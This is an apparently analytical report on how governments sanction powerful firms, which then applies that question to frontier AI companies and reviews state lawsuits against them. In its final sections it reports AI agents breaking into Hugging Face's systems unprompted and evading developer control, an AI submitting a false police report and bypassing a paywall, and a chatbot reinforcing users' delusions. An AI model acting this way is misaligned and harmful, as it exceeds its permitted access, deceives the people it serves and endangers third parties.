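Under a cap, a firm that reforms quickly pays little for the original offence. Suppose a bank gained 4 billion from breaking the law, and a sanction of 8 billion would have deterred it. A cap that costs the bank 1 billion a year would take eight years to cost that much, and a bank that satisfied its regulator after one year would keep most of its gain. Caps are therefore better at forcing repairs than at deterring offences, unless firms expect them to last. Other banks' shareholders now seem to expect caps to last. In October 2024, Citigroup's shares fell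 5% after its chief executive gave a vague answer to an analyst who asked whether the bank was under a secret cap.

Wells Fargo hired thousands of people to oversee its risks, and outside reviewers examined the results. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025 and ended the rest of the order in March 2026 (Federal Reserve 2026). Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that the bank then had no public consent orders outstanding.

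The evidence that Wells Fargo's conduct improved is weaker than the evidence that its controls did. A June 2025 letter from House Financial Services Committee Democrats lists penalties after 2018, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in investment clients' best interest. The CFPB's 2022 order covered wrongful foreclosures, illegal car repossessions and other abuses affecting more than 16 million accounts. Some of this conduct predated the asset cap, and a bank that searches its own records thoroughly will find more violations. A fair test would compare offences committed since the cap with those at similar banks.

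Some of Wells Fargo's top executives flew to Washington to argue against the cap, but the Fed imposed it anyway. Senator Elizabeth Warren later pressed the other way and got the Fed's chairman to promise that the full board would vote before lifting it. The Fed lifted the cap under a president who favoured lighter regulation, but Wells Fargo had submitted the outside review of its repairs before the 2024 election.

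The state also punished individual managers. According to Banking Dive, the former chief executive, John Stumpf, was fined $17.5 million and banned from banking. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the retail bank, was fined $17 million and pleaded guilty to a crime in 2023. Some penalties were reduced on appeal. In January 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined a former audit director $1.5 million, but it settled for $50,000 later that year (OCC 2025).

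### TD Bank and its American regulators

The cap on Wells Fargo became a model for the sanction on TD Bank. From January 2014 to October 2023, the Canadian bank's American business failed to update its controls against money laundering. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* attributes this to executives' insistence on keeping costs flat. Between 2018 and 2024, the bank chose to exclude about $18.3 trillion of transactions from automatic monitoring, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024).

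In October 2024 two American companies in TD Bank Group pleaded guilty. Financial Services Perspectives (2024) reports that the penalties totaled about $3.09 billion and that no bank had previously pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. The bank also accepted a monitor and five years of probation. The OCC limited the assets of TD's American retail banks to $434 billion. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports that the bank could have to cut those assets by up to 7%, or about $30 billion, if it misses its deadlines. The order against Wells Fargo included no such threat.

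Fortune (2024) points out that the limit does not harm current customers but blocks the bank's strategy of growing by buying American rivals. The limit does not cover TD Securities, the group's investment bank. Since the probation runs until October 2029, it is too early to judge whether the bank's conduct has changed.

TD was the tenth-largest bank in the United States, but it is the second-largest in Canada, and its worldwide assets equal about two-thirds of Canadian GDP. American regulators could limit its growth without worrying much about Canadian shareholders or jobs. Canada's anti-money-laundering agency, FINTRAC, had fined TD C$9.2 million five months before the American penalty. The two penalties covered different failures under different laws, so the gap between them does not measure Canadian leniency. But the United States imposed the heavy sanction, so the case doesn't show that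 a state can discipline a firm that is large relative to its own economy.

### The failure of Daewoo

Daewoo was Korea's second-largest business group when it collapsed in 1999. Lewis, in *Kim Woo-choong*, calls this the biggest bankruptcy in the country's history. Of the five firms, Daewoo was the one whose troubles most clearly threatened its home economy. The government let the group and its founder fail but rescued the group's companies. Chan, in *South Korea Grants Amnesty to Former Daewoo Chairman*, reports that the rescue cost the government over $32 billion, which was about 6% or 7% of a year's GDP. General Motors later bought most of the car business.

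Separating the companies from their owner limited the damage, but taxpayers still paid for the rescue and many workers lost their jobs. A group of those workers went looking for the founder, Kim Woo-choong, who had fled abroad. He returned in 2005, and in May 2006 a Seoul court convicted him of a range of frauds and sentenced him to ten years in prison. According to the ICC, some of the frauds involved fake letters of credit, the documents by which banks guarantee payment in foreign trade.

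President Roh Moo-hyun pardoned Kim 19 months later in an amnesty for 75 politicians and businessmen (JURIST's *South Korea president pardons ex-Daewoo chief, others* (2007)). Kim was 71, in poor health and no longer had a business group to run. His pardon therefore weakens the usual justification for pardoning chairmen, that the economy needs them at work. Old age, sympathy or political custom can explain it, and some of these reasons may also lie behind pardons that presidents defended on economic grounds.

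The collapse changed how other groups borrowed. Asia Times (2019) describes how the survivors cut their debts and concentrated on their main businesses, with Samsung specialising in electronics and Hyundai in cars and ships. The collapse seems to have had less effect on fraud, since SK's chairman was convicted four years later. This is probably because owners learned from Daewoo's failure that the government would not always rescue an indebted group, whereas Kim was prosecuted only six years after the collapse and was then pardoned. Asia Times adds that no Korean government since has managed to reform the chaebols without a crisis.

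### Ant Group and Alibaba

Ant Group runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps, and also arranged loans to its users. According to its prospectus for a 2020 share sale, partner banks and investors funded about 98% of the loans. Regulators had a legitimate worry, since a company that earns fees on loans but bears few of the losses has less reason to lend carefully.

In October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled its financial affiliate Ant, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. In early November the authorities stopped Ant's initial public offering days before it was due to take place. The offering was reportedly worth between $34.5 billion and $37 billion, the largest ever planned. In April 2021 the authorities fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan ($2.75 billion) for unfair practices. They also told Ant to spin off its lending business and share customer data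 with a partly state-owned credit-scoring company, according to a Financial Times report cited by Hong Kong Free Press (2023). Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. That July, the central bank fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million), and regulators said they had dealt with most of the problems and would return to normal supervision.

Bloomberg Law's *Jack Ma's Clash With Beijing Costs Ant, Alibaba $850 Billion* (2023) estimates that the two companies lost more than 200 times as much in market value as they paid in fines. Competition and a slowing economy also hurt Alibaba, so the crackdown did not cause all of the loss. Zhang's *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown* lists Tencent, Meituan and Didi among the other companies affected, and puts the total loss in the trillions. Lost market value is not the same as lost investment, but low share prices make it more expensive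 for companies to raise money, and Ant never received the money from its planned share sale. Customers could still use Alipay, but regulators ordered Ant to close its medical-aid scheme, so its users lost that service.

The sanctions changed Ant's business and who controlled it. Whether they count as discipline depends on whether obeying the law would have avoided them. If Ma's speech provoked the halt, as many observers believe, obeying the law might not have protected Ant, and even a law-breaking Ant might have gone ahead with its share sale if Ma had been quieter. In that case, other companies would have learned to avoid criticising officials. Since no independent court tested the case in public, outsiders can't tell how much of the sanction was for offences rather than the speech.

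### Conditions that recur

AT&T provides the best comparison, because the Justice Department sued it twice over related complaints. The department settled for little in 1956 and won a break-up in 1982. The main antitrust law had not changed between the two cases. By the second case, though, AT&T had competitors who could describe how it obstructed them, the failure of 1956 had embarrassed the department, and the FCC had found that it could not regulate Western Electric's prices effectively. William Baxter, who headed the antitrust division, and Harold Greene, the judge, also made it hard for the rest of the government to end the case.

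In all of these cases the sanctioned business continued to serve most of its customers. Telephone lines, bank branches and the payment app stayed open, while owners or managers lost assets, growth or control. The best argument for leniency is that a penalty would disrupt service. The American officials who settled with HSBC would have had a much weaker argument against a cap on growth, because a cap does not shut down any existing service.

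Rivals made discipline easier, though they did not always exist beforehand. Regional banks could take Wells Fargo's corporate deposits at once. Nobody could have replaced AT&T's local network in 1984, but the government did not need a replacement because it kept the network running under new owners. A state needs someone able to run the business, who may be a competitor, a new owner or the firm's own staff under different managers. Boeing is harder to discipline because its only large rival has long waiting lists, and breaking up the company would not by itself produce more aircraft.

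Protection from daily politics mattered most where other officials wanted to spare the firm. The Fed's governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and Congress does not set the Fed's budget. Congress does set the SEC's budget, and the SEC's enforcement seems to respond to local jobs. The AT&T case had fewer formal protections. Baxter was a political appointee, and the case continued partly because Attorney General Smith resented interference from other departments. A different attorney general might have dropped it.

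Korea and China acted without an independent agency because their leaders wanted action, so independence is not necessary for a heavy sanction. But without it, the same leaders can withdraw the sanction or use it for other purposes, as Kim's pardon and the doubts about Ant suggest.

### Limits of the sample

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual. Watzinger and Schnitzer count the Bell System as the only monopolist that the United States broke up under the main anti-monopoly provision in the last 100 years. Investigations that officials quietly drop leave no comparable story, so we can't infer from five successes how often states succeed. We also can't conclude that the recurring conditions are sufficient, because some firms that escaped punishment may have faced similar ones. HSBC, for example, had plenty of rivals and still avoided a conviction.

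Daewoo shouldn't count as evidence that a state can punish a powerful firm that is still healthy. By 1999 the creditors had already lost much of their money, so sparing the owner would have saved little. As in Iceland, the owner had lost his company by the time prosecutors pursued him.

AT&T and Wells Fargo are better evidence, since both were solvent and the United States was their home state. But they were large mainly in absolute terms. Wells Fargo's failure could have harmed the whole country, yet its order books and payroll were a tiny part of the American economy, and the sanction never came close to making the bank fail. Siemens is a similar case because it was a major employer in a large and varied economy.

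None of these cases involves a solvent firm that produced about a tenth of its home state's income. The closest is Samsung, whose leader went to prison while the company kept operating.

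## The economic weight and political influence of frontier AI firms

Samsung Electronics probably accounts for about 15% of Korea's GDP. No frontier AI firm has a comparable share of the American economy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in $10 billion that quarter (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Google's AI business is harder to isolate because its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising.

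### Revenue and staff

All three companies are based in California, so the table compares them with the state's GDP (about $4.5 trillion) as well as the country's (about $32 trillion). It multiplies the third-quarter revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI by four and uses Alphabet's revenue for 2025.

| Firm | Revenue per year | Share of US GDP | Share of California's GDP | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
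| Anthropic | $68 billion | 0.2% | 1.5% | 5,300 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | 0.1% | 0.9% | About 4,500 in early 2026 |
| Alphabet | $403 billion | 1.3% | 9% | About 190,000 |

These percentages compare sales with GDP, so they overstate each firm's share of output. A rough correction is possible for Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. It spent $3.15 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Subtracting the loss from personnel spending gives about $2.5 billion of value added after depreciation, or 15% of revenue. Most of the rest went to other companies, largely for computing. Official statistics would give a higher figure because they count research spending as investment and do not deduct depreciation. Even so, Anthropic's contribution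 to American GDP is probably below 0.1%.

The comparison with California is even less exact. All three firms sell worldwide, and more than half of Alphabet's revenue comes from outside the United States. Many of their staff and most of their data centres are in other states. Alphabet's 9% therefore doesn't mean that California would lose that share of its income without Google.

The revenue figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are not strictly comparable, because the companies calculated them differently. The figures also become outdated quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's yearly rate at the end of November was a quarter above the table's figure but had not changed in two months. If Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold again, it would reach about 2.5% of American GDP. That is unlikely, since its quarterly growth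 slowed from more than 140% to 47%, but a prosecution can take several years, and the defendant might be far larger by the end.

Few jobs depend directly on Anthropic and OpenAI, the two specialist firms. Anthropic employs about 0.003% of American workers, whereas Nokia employed 1.1% of Finland's in 2000. An official who worried only about layoffs would have little reason to avoid disciplining either firm. Data centres create construction jobs but employ few people once they open.

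### Investment, share prices and debts

Investment gives the government a stronger reason to care about the industry. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information processing equipment and software was 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. This figure overstates the effect of AI because it includes other computing equipment and much of the hardware was imported. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and $7 billion of that goes on imported servers, GDP rises by $3 billion. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, allowed for imports and put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at roughly zero. Without AI, the money might also have gone into other projects.

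Officials may still fear that sanctioning an AI firm will reduce investment, as the theory of structural power predicts. The four largest American cloud companies planned to invest some $650 billion in 2026, about 2% of GDP, and Alphabet alone expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. A sanction on one firm would reduce this spending only if it led investors to expect lower earnings across the whole industry.

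The stock market is another source of pressure. Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November 2026 at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they closed the next day at $88.91, a fifth below the opening price. Anthropic is now worth perhaps 2% of the American stock market, whereas Nokia made up 70% of Helsinki's. But its shares are spreading among ordinary savers, and a research firm cited by Reuters expects index funds to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. A regulator who announced a severe sanction would slightly lower the value of many people's pensions.

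California has a more direct interest because it taxes capital gains as income, at up to 13.3%. Anthropic's seven co-founders held shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. If they sold a tenth of those shares, the state might collect about $2 billion, just under 1% of its yearly general budget. Employees' sales could bring in more. But the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the tax usually doesn't apply to donated shares.

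Debts and contracts make the firms important to other companies. Anthropic has signed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases over roughly the next two decades, almost all for computing. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, had earlier counted $417 billion in future leases alone.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders and shareholders. Google is due about $121.3 billion for cloud services. It bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering, and Zinner reports that it will provide up to another $10 billion in financing if certain conditions are met. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help Anthropic pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of shares. AMD, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC also took part in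 the $26 billion private share sale.

Critics call such deals circular financing, because a supplier's money can return to it as sales. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI firm, which spends it all on the investor's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and owns a stake in its customer. If the customer fails, the chip maker loses both future sales and the value of its stake. The guarantees chaebol companies gave one another before 1997 spread losses in a similar way, but an investor can lose no more than it invested, while a guarantor is liable for the whole debt it guaranteed.

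The danger depends on the supplier. Alphabet made an operating profit of $129 billion in 2025 and could survive losing Anthropic as a customer. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, reportedly agreed to provide OpenAI with $300 billion of computing over five years and has borrowed heavily to build data centres. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle's lenders might be in trouble before OpenAI's shareholders had lost everything.

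Anthropic is not close to failure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, from which it expected to net about $117 billion. It could pay a fine of several billion dollars without delaying any data centres. OpenAI has less room to absorb a fine because it was still "far off from profitability", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

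### Founders and chaebol families

The families behind the four largest chaebols control them through chains of shareholdings, with about 2% of the shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes a simpler method of control. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no right to profits. The founders own about 10% of Anthropic. If they give away 80% of that, as pledged, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of those votes.

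Under Anthropic's dual-class share structure, ordinary shareholders can't remove the managers after a scandal. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that holders of the public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. Shareholders without control would bear almost all of a fine, as they do in a chaebol, which strengthens the case for penalties on individual executives.

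But Anthropic's founders have less power than a chaebol family in other ways. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company, though Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Founder control ends if fewer than three of the seven remain in the holding company for 90 days, whereas a chaebol family can pass control to its children. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share follows the public vote.

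Because seven people share control, a court could imprison or ban one of them without leaving the company leaderless. A Korean judge spared Hyundai's chairman prison to protect the economy, but that argument would be weaker here.

Anthropic also lacks the dozens of affiliates that let chaebol families move money from companies they barely own into companies they own outright. A similar conflict of interest could arise with Google, which is both a supplier and a shareholder and would gain if Anthropic overpaid for computing. Google and Amazon hold mostly non-voting shares, which limits their power to arrange such overpayments.

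Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a narrow majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board.

### How easily customers could switch

If a regulator ordered one AI firm to stop serving a model, customers could turn to several others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer models of similar ability. *Open-weight* models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, are some months behind. Some customers already move between firms. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery in the third quarter to better models and aggressive price cuts.

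Some customers could switch within days, because a program that sends text to one model can usually send it to another. A company whose AI agents handle payments or write software would need longer to test that the new model behaves as expected. At the end of September, Anthropic had about 250 customers that had each spent more than $10 million in the previous year, and these probably have the most to test.

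Computing capacity might be a tighter constraint. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. This suggests that spare capacity is scarce and that rivals could not immediately absorb all of its customers. But if the company disappeared, cloud providers, which own many of the data centres it uses, could lease them to its competitors, though some software would need adapting to different chips.

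An individual AI firm may be easy to replace even if the industry as a whole is systemically important. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives the example of a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safety rules, which might work on several companies' systems before any of them could respond. If a regulator had to suspend every similar model, customers could switch only to older or weaker ones.

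### The dispute over "too big to fail"

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for loans to buy chips. Friar withdrew the remark within a day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that other firms would carry on if it failed. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major frontier companies.

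Altman's statement did not rule out every form of public money for OpenAI. The week before Friar's remark, the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Such a credit would help every firm that builds data centres, without committing the government to rescue a failing one.

Even an unspoken promise of a bailout could make firms less careful, because it limits how much they expect to lose. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this effect *charity hazard*. Suppose an AI firm has assets of $250 billion and a 1% risk of causing an accident that would cost other people $500 billion. Society's expected loss is $5 billion, but the firm's is $2.5 billion because it can lose no more than it owns. If the firm believes the government would cover losses beyond the first $50 billion, its expected loss falls to $0.5 billion.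 A $1 billion safety measure that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society and for a firm that expected no bailout, but not for a firm that expected one.

The expectation of rescue also reduces demand for insurance, an effect called charity hazard. The firm in the example has no financial reason to buy more than $50 billion of cover. If the law made it insure the full $250 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $2.5 billion but could drop most of that charge if the firm adopted the safety measure, so the firm would adopt it. Charity hazard is therefore a reason to require insurance. Trout recommends requiring it only for catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that the main AI developers own jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and might benefit from such a law, although it did not fund the article.

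The scheme depends on the insurer's ability to pay and to judge the risk. Insurers worldwide paid about $137 billion for all the natural disasters of 2024, so a $250 billion policy for one firm is far beyond current practice. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes to estimate probabilities from. If the government ended up guaranteeing the insurer, that would be another form of bailout.

A different remedy draws on bank regulation, which requires large banks to hold extra capital because their failure would hurt others. Mehta proposes an equivalent status, the "Systemically Important AI Institution", for developers whose failure or compromise would have wide effects. The requirements would tighten as a company's footprint grew and would mostly consist of more testing, independent audits, limits on what models can access, and slower deployment.

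The proposal's main measure of risk multiplies three numbers: the computing power used to train a model, how independently it can act, and how many systems and users it reaches. The last two range from 0 to 1. If two models have the same training compute and independence, but one scores 0.5 for reach and the other 0.05, the first counts as ten times as risky and needs stronger safeguards. The scheme would start with models that companies use internally, and participation would be voluntary because no American agency currently has the power to require it.

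These safeguards could make a disaster less likely, but they do little about a failure caused by debt. A bank can use its capital to absorb losses, while an AI firm can't use safety testing to pay suppliers such as Oracle. The proposal also depends on political support. In 2023, American officials tightened the rules for designating systemically important financial firms, but in 2026 those rules were already facing a partial reversal.

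Sacks's answer implies the opposing view, that AI is not a natural monopoly, meaning an industry that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Large firms have an advantage because training a leading model costs billions, while serving one more customer costs little by comparison. But several companies have paid for training and still compete on price, and when one develops a new method, the others soon catch up. This is a convincing argument that rivals could replace a single developer that failed now. It is weaker as a forecast, since OpenAI's losses may push it to merge or shrink, which would reduce competition. It also doesn't cover a crisis in which investors lose faith in all AI firms at once and the firms' suppliers can't repay their loans.

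### Lobbying, elections and government contracts

Frontier AI firms' access to politicians is easy to document. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Meta stood beside President Trump at a White House briefing after a meeting on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, which is small for companies of their value. Alphabet spent several times as much.

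Election contributions were much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, though OpenAI itself did not contribute. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI employees' donations were closer to Anthropic's position than to their own leaders'.

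The industry thus paid for both sides of the debate, so its total spending is a weak measure of its power to get a particular law. The money also did not make AI popular. Reuters suggests that AI arguably helped Democrats sceptical of data centres win the November 2026 midterm elections. This fits Callander's argument that money is only one source of political power, since AI firms have few workers who vote and limited public sympathy. But election results are a poor test of donors' influence, because donors often back candidates who would have won anyway.

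Results in legislatures are mixed too. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a safety bill that OpenAI and Google had opposed. He noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main stated objection was that the bill covered only the largest models, whatever their use. A year later he signed a milder law that Anthropic supported. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws that much of the industry had wanted. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The veto and the order matched what companies had asked for, but both politicians also had their own reasons, and the public record doesn't show how much the companies influenced either decision.

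In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's plan to become a more conventional business. OpenAI denied having plans to leave. In October the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead, with conditions on safety and on the nonprofit's control. Altman said he had told California's attorney general that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Pressure from the company may have contributed to the approval, but the conditions suggest that the officials also had some bargaining power.

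Government contracts make the government and its suppliers depend on each other. In July 2025 the Defense Department offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, the full amount is about 0.3% of a year's revenue at its current rate. The department may come to need the models more than the companies need its money, particularly for classified work, where few products are approved.

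In a dispute with the US defence department in February 2026, Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label usually reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. A federal judge in California blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, finding that they probably punished the company for its public criticism.

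The measures show that a home government was willing to hurt one of its leading AI firms when a rival could take over the work, although they were not discipline in the sense of a penalty for breaking the law. The military gave itself six months to phase out Claude, so replacing it was possible but not immediate.

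## Enforcement against AI firms so far

The federal government cut off Anthropic in February 2026 without accusing the company of breaking a law. State governments have accused AI firms of lawbreaking, mainly OpenAI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, eight more states sued on 14 October, and California, its home state, sued on 16 November. No court has reached a verdict in any of these cases, so they show that officials will take on a leading AI firm but not how severely they can punish one.

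### California's suit over the July incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone directing them to. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued less than seven weeks later. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. It names no executives, but it lists 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add people or companies later.

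The complaint's caption cites two laws that apply to every business. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The second concerns public nuisance, which is interference with a right that a whole community shares. California argues that everyone who relies on a connected computer bears the risk of OpenAI's experiments, and that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable".

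California's SB 53, a newer law written for frontier AI developers, fits the incident badly. As enacted in 2025, it treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, and neither appears in the reports of the July attack. A model's deception of its developer can also be reportable, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's candour. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. It told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If OpenAI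 described its testing as safe while it knew of dozens of failures, the undisclosed incidents would help the state prove that those statements were misleading.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Pusateri pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports published since July. Lecher (2026), in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, quotes the company's August promise of better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. These changes may help OpenAI in court, since a judge has less reason to order what a company has already done. But a company can reverse a voluntary change, which is a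 common reason for judges to issue an order anyway.

The objection that California singled out OpenAI has some basis. In the same month, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that Anthropic's AI submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall protecting Georgia's vote count data. Anthropic has more revenue than OpenAI, but the seriousness of the incidents is a simpler explanation for California's choice than firm size. Hundreds of agents attacking a company for two and a half days is more serious than one false tip. The nonprofits have a harder case to make than Bonta, because private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property through the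 unfair practice.

### What California could win

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. The size of the penalties depends almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. If the judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000 in total, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the judge counted each of a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

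California courts have sometimes found very large numbers of violations in a single case. In a case over the marketing of pelvic implants, a judge counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications by Johnson & Johnson, and the company owed $302 million after an appeal. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled the public therefore exposes OpenAI to much larger penalties than the incidents alone would.

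The profits are harder to calculate. OpenAI did not sell anything to Hugging Face, and testing earns no revenue by itself. The state could argue that weak safeguards saved OpenAI money or let it release new models sooner, but it would have to estimate what careful testing would have cost and how long it would have taken.

A court order could cost OpenAI more than any of these payments. California wants a judge to make the company stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. A mild order might repeat the promises OpenAI made in August, while a severe one might forbid it to test its most capable models until an outside reviewer approved the safeguards. That would work much like the cap on Wells Fargo's growth, since existing customers could keep using ChatGPT while the cost of the delay rose every week.

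The nuisance claim is the more uncertain of the two. Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customer datasets, while OpenAI said the incident affected no customer data or service. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. But the state must show a danger to the public at large, and most of the harm it fears, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals, has not happened.

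California cities and counties have won money with this doctrine before, but slowly. Their litigation against lead paint makers for creating a public nuisance in people's homes began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Even if the OpenAI case took half as long, the models at issue would be long obsolete when it ended.

OpenAI has so far replied only through public statements. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due at the start of December.

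### Florida and eight other states

The suits by Florida and the eight states mainly concern ChatGPT's effect on its users. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Florida also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Florida prosecutors are conducting a separate criminal investigation, opened after they read conversations between ChatGPT and a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025.

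The defendants moved the Florida case to federal court, but in September a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added more safety measures (Kveglis (2026), *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, those measures would have to come from third parties, and the order would also bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors.

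Florida would lose little if it won, because OpenAI is headquartered in California and its founders and staff pay tax on their shares there. Florida has millions of ChatGPT users whom its officials can claim to protect. The request may also reflect a sincere view of the danger.

The eight states that sued on 14 October are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own courts under its own consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it. They also allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want courts to restrict self-improving AI models unless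 OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for younger users, including parental controls and break reminders, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) expects the company's defence to resemble Meta's. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's answers are speech protected by the US constitution, and that the people harmed were in crisis before they used the product. The states would answer that they are suing over OpenAI's safety claims, which they can challenge as false advertising without regulating what ChatGPT writes.

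States have used this strategy successfully against Meta. A New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge added $567 million. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement with nearly every state of up to $18 billion, about 9% of its 2025 revenue. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures. California, Meta's home state, was among the states that had sued. OpenAI is far less wealthy than Meta, so it would find a settlement of the same size much harder to pay.

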